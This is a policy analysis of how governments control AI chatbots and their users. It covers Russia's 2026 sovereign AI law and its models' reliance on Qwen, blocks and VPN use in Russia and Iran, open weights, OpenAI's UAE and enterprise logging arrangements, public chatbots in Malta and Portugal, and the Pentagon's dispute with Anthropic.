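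The argument therefore holds only if the domestic service is good enough, there is enough computing power to run it for everyone who switches, and most people cannot or will not evade the block. It also assumes that people could use the foreign service before it was blocked.

### Russia's abandoned ban

Russia came close to testing the argument in 2026. On 18 March its digital ministry opened a four-week consultation on a draft AI law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The draft would have let the government prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI, which officials described as systems that send users' data and questions out of Russia. Most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have fallen into this category, according to The Mainstream (2026).

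CoinGeek's *Russia safeguards data with ban on foreign AI tools* describes a proposal that would have required foreign AI services with more than 500,000 daily users to store their users' data in Russia for three years, and allowed Russia to ban or restrict those that refused. Soloviova (2026) adds in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* that the owners of AI services of this size would have taken on the duties of "organisers of information dissemination", the companies from which the FSB can demand stored messages. She does not limit these duties to foreign services, so the proposal would probably also have settled whether Sber's GigaChat has them.

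A company such as OpenAI would have had to choose between storing its Russian users' conversations where Russian police could get them and losing those users. Some of them would have moved to domestic chatbots. Either choice would have made it easier for the Russian state to control individual users.

The parliament passed a much milder law on 8 July. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the final text dropped the ban on cross-border AI. A threshold of 500,000 daily Russian users remains, but it now determines which websites must let people label AI-made content, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

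A presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan* reports that the state-controlled oil company Rosneft doubted that "sovereign" models were feasible. Industry representatives pointed out that Russia had no fully sovereign models, because most relied on foreign components and open datasets, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*. The business objections fit the substitution argument well, since companies resist losing tools they can't replace, but it is unclear how much they mattered compared with the legal objections.

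### What the final law does

The law, which President Putin signed on 26 July, covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national".

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | A company under Russian control |
| Foreign components | Not allowed; the developer must be able to repeat the whole training process, including its starting weights | Allowed under an open licence |
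| Users' questions and data | Stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
| Content | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" |

Developers of approved models can get state support and easier access to training data. From March 2027, the Russian government can also specify cases in which only approved models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of these "sensitive" areas. Foreign models in use there by 1 March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

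Businesses otherwise remain free to choose, according to Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026). But Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, warn that the government's list may be longer than expected. Russia has in effect replaced a general ban with the power to exclude foreign AI from one area at a time, though nothing in the law stops a private person from using ChatGPT.

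The law does not list forbidden questions, but Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* argues that developers may filter more than they have to in order to pass the check on values. It also quotes Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital minister, as saying in April that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers.

The rule about data centres probably matters more for monitoring individuals than the check on values, because it keeps users' questions to approved models within reach of a Russian court or the FSB. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the Russian software company InfoWatch, complained that the law has almost no privacy protections and will cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. If she is right about the monopoly, the government will have to deal with only two companies.

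### How far Russian models depend on Chinese ones

Most of the leading Russian models could not qualify as sovereign. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe ran tests and concluded that Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online shop Wildberries had all built their models on Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba. Yandex acknowledges in its documentation that it started training the model behind its assistant Alisa from Qwen's weights, and that starting from random weights would have taken about ten times as long.

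In July 2026, according to Respublica, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, publicly accused Yandex of only fine-tuning Qwen to make YandexGPT-5, and Yandex denied it. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a company can start from someone else's weights and then do a lot of its own training.

T-Bank is more open about its methods. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports the bank's estimate that building on an existing model costs up to 90 per cent less than training one from scratch. In *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the bank's developers recommend adapting a strong multilingual model as a practical way to serve languages with limited resources.

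Sber's GigaChat is the main exception. *GigaChat Family* (2025) states that it was trained from scratch for Russian, and the latest version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has its own architecture. Its developers have acknowledged taking inspiration from the design of China's DeepSeek V3, but that is different from starting with another company's weights. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. The most independent Russian model may therefore be a worse substitute for ChatGPT than the Russian models built on Qwen.

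Russian models do better than foreign ones on some tasks that require particular knowledge, according to an account of work at ITMO University in CNews' *Ограничение данных для российских моделей приведет к потере их конкурентного преимущества* (2026).

Russia is also short of computing power. bne IntelliNews puts Russian companies' total budget for AI hardware this year at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, about 1/300 of what four American companies planned to invest. Recorded imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level, although this figure omits some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sberbank was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

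### What Russians already use

Despite these problems, the most popular chatbot in Russia is a domestic one, Alisa. In September 2026, 48 per cent of the population over the age of 12 used it at least once, compared with 11 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 per cent for GigaChat, according to figures from the research company Mediascope reported in Sostav.ru's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026). These figures leave out chatbots inside messaging apps and AI answers in search engines. Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026) reports that domestic services account for 63 per cent of the weekly audience.

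A different ranking, based on popularity among social media users from March to May, put ChatGPT and Claude ahead of Alisa (Vedomosti's *«Алиса AI» вошла в топ‑3 самых популярных нейросетей в России* (2026)). It probably covered a more technically minded group than Mediascope did. Still, tens of millions of Russians have moved to a provider that the FSB can take to court, without the state having to ban ChatGPT. They may have moved simply because Alisa is free of the obstacles that foreign companies and sanctions create for Russian users.

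Foreign companies have recently created more of these obstacles. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic changed its rules so that nobody could use Claude through an organisation registered in Russia, even from a country where Claude is available. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated that about nine in ten active Russian accounts then ran into restrictions, ranging from identity checks to a complete block, and that fewer than 5 per cent of the people asked to prove their identity succeeded (ComNews, *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису*, 2026). These estimates are rough, because the company based them on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users. But if they are approximately right, Anthropic shut out more Russian users of Claude in a few weeks than the Russian government had.

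Many Russian customers are turning to Chinese models rather than Russian ones. On Kodik, a Russian platform that offers several models, the Chinese share of requests rose from 15.4 per cent in May to 38 per cent in November, so most of this growth probably came before Anthropic's change. Even on Yandex's own business platform, Yandex models processed only 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

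Something similar happened when Russia tried to replace Telegram with Max, a domestic messaging app that the government promotes heavily. More than 107 million users have registered, but they tend to limit their use of it because of its surveillance features, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. In March 2026, as Russia was blocking Telegram, the combined number of Russians using Turkey's BiP, South Korea's KakaoTalk and China's WeChat rose by 60 per cent, to more than 3 million. That is far fewer than have registered with Max, but it suggests that people who distrust a domestic service will look for another foreign one. To move all such people to Alisa or GigaChat, Russia would have to shut out chatbots from friendly countries as well as American ones.

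### Iran and China

Iran has also tried to build a domestic alternative, with far fewer resources. It presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, about five months after the project began. The platform combines open-source technology with Iranian infrastructure and includes language models, software agents and applications for various industries. At the launch, Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes behind it, said that it used no foreign programming interfaces and that "if the internet is cut off, nothing will happen to the platform". Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* describes the launch.

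The final version was due in March 2026. By then Iran was at war and had cut almost everyone off from the foreign internet. Heidarkhani (2026), in *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps*, collected complaints for the opposition broadcaster Iran International from Iranians who had turned to domestic messaging apps, the state's online school platform and a domestic search engine, Zarebin. One person said that uploading a single image to the messaging app Rubika could take an hour. Others feared that the apps let the government monitor their phones. Another user reported that Zarebin found nothing for "women's underwear" but gave useful results for men's.

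People who write to an opposition broadcaster are unlikely to be typical, and none of those quoted mentions a domestic chatbot. But their complaints show that Iran was willing to force people onto poor substitutes. At up to $40 million a day, the direct cost could have reached about $3.5 billion over the 88 days, and an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put indirect losses at up to twice that. A good domestic service might have reduced the cost, but the government cut off the foreign internet without one.

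Iranian officials disagree about whether they could make such a system permanent. RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* (2026) quotes Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, as saying in May that Chinese equipment for permanently restricting the internet was already in the country. Two weeks earlier, Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, said that copying China's domestic internet was "in no way feasible" for Iran, because China's depends on more than a billion people and a vast internal market. Amir Rashidi, who works on digital rights at the Miaan Group, warns that other governments could copy Iran's system cheaply, because Iran added its restrictions to an existing network instead of building a Chinese-style system over decades.

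China comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Its people cannot officially use ChatGPT or Claude, its network filters are effective, and its own companies make some of the best models in the world. But the order of events suggests that China did not need such good models of its own to exclude the American ones. Freedom House reported in 2023 that China was already moving to block foreign chatbots, and DeepSeek did not match the best American systems on several tests until early 2025. The exclusion may even have helped Chinese companies by leaving them a huge market to themselves.

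China and Iran show that a government can shut out foreign chatbots without having an excellent domestic one. A good substitute probably matters more to how long the government can keep them out than to whether it shuts them out in the first place. It probably also matters more to governments that worry more than these two about angering businesses and voters.

### Getting around a block with a VPN

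A block on foreign chatbots moves people to domestic ones only if it works. On 6 and 7 September 2026, people in 27 Russian regions complained that they couldn't open ChatGPT. The technology site Comss tested five connections in Russia and found that each broke while the device was setting up encryption with chatgpt.com, before the request reached OpenAI. Other OpenAI addresses still worked, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). A filter that reads server names would be expected to produce this pattern, but nobody established who was responsible. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that access returned after a few hours.

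If Russia did block ChatGPT for good, many people would already have a way around it. Using a VPN is not illegal in Russia, and estimates of how many people do so vary with the question and the method:

- In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Russian Field, more than 50 per cent of Russians aged 18 to 45 admitted using one, according to Kolomychenko (2026).
- The share of all Russians who say they use one rose from 23 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2026, according to Reuters figures in Brandsit's *Internet censorship in Russia is driving an increase in VPN use*.
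- A model based on web searches suggests up to 66 million users, or more than 45 per cent of the population, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

Downloads are a worse guide, because people often install several VPNs in case one stops working. The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026) describes a woman who needs a new one about every six months. Even so, Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier (Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026)). That month, when Russia was blocking Telegram almost completely, 49 per cent of respondents told the Levada Center that they still read Telegram channels, according to Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026).

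A block that this many people get around can still be useful to a government. People who use a chatbot for recipes or homework may not bother with a VPN when they can easily use Alisa. Those who do use one are probably more determined or more skilled, and some of them have political reasons. The block would therefore give the state access to many more ordinary conversations than politically important ones. Russia also keeps trying to make the block harder to evade. Its regulator has spent 2.27 billion rubles, or roughly $27 million, on traffic filters that use machine learning, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026).

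A VPN also has limits that better technology would not fix. It can't get a user past a company that asks for proof of identity, as Anthropic now does with some Russians, and it helps little under a whitelist like Iran's.

### Running a model at home

A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer needs neither a VPN nor an AI provider. Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models, and people in the Russian AI market think Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, according to Meduza. The Human Rights Foundation counts China's Kimi K3 among the most capable open-weight models so far.

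Few people could run a model as large as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra themselves. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 432 gigabytes alone, far more than an ordinary computer has. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4.5 gigabytes and fits on many laptops.

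Small models can still be useful. A version of Qwen with 9 billion parameters beat an open model from OpenAI more than ten times its size on most language tests, though not on reasoning and coding, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba’s latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*. It could probably explain a legal term or draft a letter, but it would be less reliable on difficult questions and wouldn't have current information, such as which lawyers are taking protest cases this week.

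Running a model on a personal computer takes less skill than it used to. HRF recommends a beginners' video on LM Studio, an application for installing and running models, and notes that Meta and Nvidia have released models that run on personal computers. For people who want a larger model, it mentions services such as Tinfoil, which runs Kimi K3 on its own hardware and says that encryption prevents it from reading users' questions. Users have to trust Tinfoil's design, though, and a government could block the service like any other website.

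Running a model on a home computer still carries some risks. Police who seize the computer can read any saved conversations, and a Chinese model still censors what it was trained to censor. Evasive answers about Taiwan, for example, might not bother an Iranian but probably would bother a Chinese dissident.

### Who gains more from open weights

Open weights help both the governments that want domestic chatbots and the people who want to avoid them. Yandex and T-Bank saved most of the training time or cost by starting with Qwen, and Iran built its platform on open-source technology. No foreign company can switch these models off, so a government can cut its links abroad and keep using them. Likewise, a student in Tehran or Moscow who has downloaded Qwen has a copy that her own government can't switch off.

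Open models like Qwen help the government on a much larger scale than they help people avoid domestic AI. Yandex needed one team and one set of data centres to turn Qwen into Alisa, an assistant that nearly half of Russia uses. Each person who wants to avoid Alisa by running a model at home needs a suitable computer, patience and a reason to prefer a weaker chatbot. There are no good figures for how many Russians or Iranians run models at home, but it is surely a small fraction of the number who use domestic services.

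Without open weights, Russia would have had a weaker substitute and perhaps less reason to risk a ban. But Yandex introduced its first YandexGPT model in May 2023, and Iran shut out foreign services with much poorer alternatives, so withholding Qwen would not have reliably kept ChatGPT available. It would also have left people in both countries with fewer private options. Open weights have probably made it somewhat easier for states to monitor most users, because they made domestic chatbots better. But the few people who are in real danger and can run a model themselves get more protection from open weights than any foreign provider can offer, because there is no company for the police to approach.

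## Local hosting of foreign models, and domestic AI under courts

Yandex built Alisa from a copy of the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and runs the service itself, so Alibaba has no part in logging or suspending Alisa's users. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their best models, so a government that wants to host those models domestically has to share control with an American company. Their contract largely determines which of them can read a user's conversations or close an account.

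### Who holds the keys and the logs

Meinhardt and colleagues sort American "sovereign cloud" products by who runs them. In the lightest version, the American company runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time. In the next version, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. In France, Bleu uses Microsoft's technology, and S3NS, which the French group Thales controls, uses Google's. In the strictest version, security-cleared local staff manage a cloud that is disconnected from the supplier's network. Defence and security agencies are the main users of this version.

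Organisations can also buy ChatGPT as a "workspace", a set of accounts that an employer, university or ministry administers while OpenAI runs the service. Some entries in this table are inferences from who administers each system:

| Arrangement | Who can read conversations | Who sets the filters | Who can remove one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company runs a local cloud | The customer, and usually the American company while it processes the text | The customer, within the supplier's rules | The customer |
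| Local partner runs American technology | The customer, and possibly the partner | The customer, within the supplier's rules | The customer or the partner |
| Disconnected system | Local staff | Local staff | Local staff |
| ChatGPT workspace | The organisation and OpenAI | OpenAI, with some extra limits set by the organisation | The organisation or OpenAI |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, apart from what its developer trained in | Whoever runs the model |

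The owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can monitor individual users and control their accounts. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes a tool that gives owners a time-stamped record of users' conversations, uploaded files and stored memories. Owners can also link the workspace to a staff directory, so that accounts open and close as people join and leave. In December 2025 OpenAI added login records and cut the delay in exporting logs to minutes.

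OpenAI designed these tools for organisations such as banks and hospitals, which often have a legal duty to keep records, but it also offers them to universities. If the woman who asked about protest lawyers were a student using her university's account, the university could read her question and remove her from the workspace without asking OpenAI. A ministry that controls the university could tell it to do so.

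Encryption keys would not help the student. According to OpenAI's guide to customer-managed keys, OpenAI encrypts stored content with one key, and the customer holds a master key that locks the first. To read the content, OpenAI's software must get the customer's system to unlock the first key. The customer can withdraw permission, which cuts OpenAI off from everything it stored earlier. This protects the university if it falls out with OpenAI or fears a later American demand for its data. But while the service is running, OpenAI can still decrypt the student's conversations, and the university can export them.

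### OpenAI's agreements with the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering governments local data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens through OpenAI for Countries, a programme coordinated with the American government (OpenAI, 2025). Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Freedom House rates "not free". Meinhardt and colleagues quote OpenAI's defence that working with non-democratic governments "can help them become more liberal".

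OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and names G42 among the partners. It also promises to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The announcement does not mention logs, encryption keys or filters.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes an option for an organisation to have its conversations, files and memories stored in the UAE and processed by the model on chips there. Login records and billing details may be stored elsewhere, and OpenAI may also check passwords and route requests outside the country. The option is available to organisations and software developers but not for personal accounts, so we can infer little from local storage about the conversations of a Dubai resident who signs up for ChatGPT at home.

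More people may soon use ChatGPT through an organisation. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed on 2 November 2026. Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to help check applications against regulations, starting with food imports, but still make the final decision. Under another, a five-year agreement, OpenAI will provide its models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools through Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.

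The second agreement matters more for individual users because Inception42 belongs to G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and, as national security adviser, the country's most senior security official. If Inception42 administers the accounts, it will hold pupils' conversations.

The UAE also wants some influence over ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version for the Emirati government that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to fine-tune its existing model for this version. The public would keep the global version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI would withhold content that Emirati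 law prohibits and tell users when it did so.

OpenAI published its own rules, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the same day. They allow localisation to change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". When the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its users will be better informed than users of Chinese models, which often change the subject without disclosing it.

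However, OpenAI makes these two promises only for services it provides directly to consumers. They would apparently not cover a school assistant that Inception42 built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's broader bans, including one on helping with persecution or mass surveillance, apply to every deployment.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* that such partnerships raise "serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands". The article also says OpenAI has not explained who decides what counts as a local value. The February rules only partly answer this, because they limit what a government can change in ChatGPT itself but do not specify who chooses the settings of the government's own version.

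How much control the UAE is getting over individual users depends on several facts that are not public. OpenAI's announcements and rules do not specify who will own the school workspaces, whether Inception42's staff can open them, who will hold the keys, or what happens if Emirati police ask for one pupil's conversations. If a ministry or Inception42 owns the workspaces, the UAE will be able to read and suspend individual pupils about as easily as if it had built the model itself. If pupils get personal accounts instead, Emirati police would have to approach OpenAI, whose policy allows it to refuse.

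### Public chatbots in Europe and India

Malta, a democracy, also distributes ChatGPT through the state. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that all Maltese citizens could have ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, free for a year. According to the Government of Malta (2026), people must first complete a course of about two hours, and they can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead of ChatGPT. They access the course through eID, the national online identity system. A state agency, the MDIA, runs the programme.

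Malta's free subscription is conditional on passing a course, and the agency knows who passed and received one. But it has no obvious way to read their conversations, since ChatGPT Plus is normally a personal account with no workspace owner. Anyone who doesn't want to identify themselves to the agency can still pay for ChatGPT or use the free version. Malta is rationing a subsidy, which is much less worrying than Iran's rationing of internet access.

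*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes Portugal's main public-service chatbot, which does not ask users to register, log in or otherwise identify themselves. It opened on the government portal gov.pt in January 2025 and helps people find their way around more than 2,300 services, from passports to pensions. A large technology company runs it, and the researchers could obtain hardly any technical information about it, so it is unclear what the chatbot logs.

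The University of Lisbon team built a domestic alternative using open-weight models on a single machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. The program first checks whether a question concerns public services. If so, it finds up to three relevant pages on the portal, which the model uses to answer. Otherwise, the user gets a message that the question is outside the program's scope. The researchers found that a small local model could match the commercial service on this kind of task.

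Replacing the commercial chatbot with the Lisbon one would move people's questions from a technology company to a Portuguese institution that the government can more easily compel. That would be a serious loss for users in Russia, but it matters less in Portugal, partly because the chatbot has little reason to collect names and partly because of the courts. European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The law has exceptions for policing and national security, but judges can limit those. In 2022 Portugal's Constitutional Court struck down rules requiring telecom operators to store everyone's traffic and location records for a year.

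India offers weaker legal protection. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Sarvam, an Indian company that trains models mainly on Indian data and promises to keep users' voice recordings on Indian servers under Indian law. That keeps the recordings away from American companies, but India's 2023 data protection act lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. A Sarvam user's legal protection from the Indian state therefore depends heavily on how the government uses that exemption.

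### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has independent courts and several of the world's leading AI companies, so it is a good test of how much a government can get from an unwilling domestic provider. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

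Acting attorney general Todd Blanche, defending the government's position, wrote that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if it was going to build them into sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). This argument has some merit, because elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for how they use force. Anthropic maintained that it could decline to sell its product for uses it thought dangerous. The Pentagon could then have bought from another supplier.

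The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Officials had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industries essential to national defence. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The courts disagreed about the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after acting against it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider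 it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic kept refusing both uses, and the Pentagon did not get unrestricted access. But by refusing, Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract and other defence business, whereas Yandex was fined $124 for denying the FSB access to Alisa. A smaller company might well have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The episode suggests that courts protect a provider's right to refuse only partly, and only after months of litigation.

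The dispute is less direct evidence about control over individual users than the phrase "mass surveillance" suggests. It concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude, for example to analyse data about Americans that the Pentagon had obtained elsewhere. In the positions both sides made public, the Pentagon did not ask for the conversations of Claude's own users. Investigators still need a subpoena or warrant to get those.

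OpenAI has since adopted a similar limit in its principles for national security partnerships, which rule out "mass domestic surveillance" and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so a large programme with legal authority and some limits might not fall under the definition.

### Control over which models come out

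The American government had more immediate success with export controls. A Commerce Department order based on them forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July 2026. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order on AI calls for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

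Power over releases, which determines what models anyone can have, is different from power over individual users. A government could in theory control every release without knowing who uses the models or what they ask.

In practice, the power to cut off access to AI models can help a government obtain information about their users, as it did when Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity before the Commerce Department restored access to its models. A company that loses revenue each day its best model is unavailable has little leverage to dispute what it must report.

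A government has much less of this leverage over a foreign company. It can block a foreign model, but its country then loses the model, while the developer may lose only one market. This leverage is an advantage of having AI companies at home, whether the government uses it for good purposes such as safety testing or for surveillance.

### Services built so that nobody can monitor them

A provider can protect users from both governments and its own staff by making conversations unavailable, most simply by not storing them. OpenAI offers this option to approved business customers, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*.

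But the business customer may keep its own copy. If Inception42 built an app on OpenAI's models under such an agreement, it could log every question users asked. A government could also order the provider to start keeping records, as an American court did with ChatGPT conversations that would otherwise have been deleted, but the order couldn't recover records the provider had already destroyed.

A stronger design lets the provider process questions that its staff cannot read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the start-up Tinfoil both work roughly this way. The user's device encrypts the question so that only a particular secure server can open it. Before sending anything, the device checks a statement, signed by the server's hardware, that identifies the software the server is running. If someone has added a program to record conversations, the software identified in the statement no longer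 matches the published version, and the device does not connect.

The user has to trust whoever makes the hardware and checks the software. The design does not hide that she used the service, and her telecom operator may still learn something from the size and timing of the traffic. The design also doesn't prevent political filtering, because a server can run a censored model as securely as an uncensored one.

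A government could also order the company to change the software or stop offering it. British officials reportedly did something similar when they ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain in February 2025.

Letting people use a service without an account, as Portugal does, means their questions are not linked to their names. This protection is fairly weak, because the server still receives an internet address, and people asking about their own pension or immigration case often describe themselves. It is also the easiest design to reverse, since a government that runs the service could add a login page in a day. Chinese law already requires providers to verify users' identities.

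Access to a model is hardest to withdraw once its weights are published. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download it and run it without telling the Swiss government. The state-controlled telecom company Swisscom also hosts Apertus for businesses, and the provider of any hosted version could keep logs of its use. Switzerland could stop publishing new versions or make websites remove the existing ones, but it couldn't delete the copies people already have.

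Governments also benefit from the permanence of open weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights also free a state from a supplier's conditions of use, and treats this as the practical lesson of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency that wanted to use AI to analyse records on millions of the country's citizens could download a capable model and run it on its own computers, and no company could refuse to allow it.
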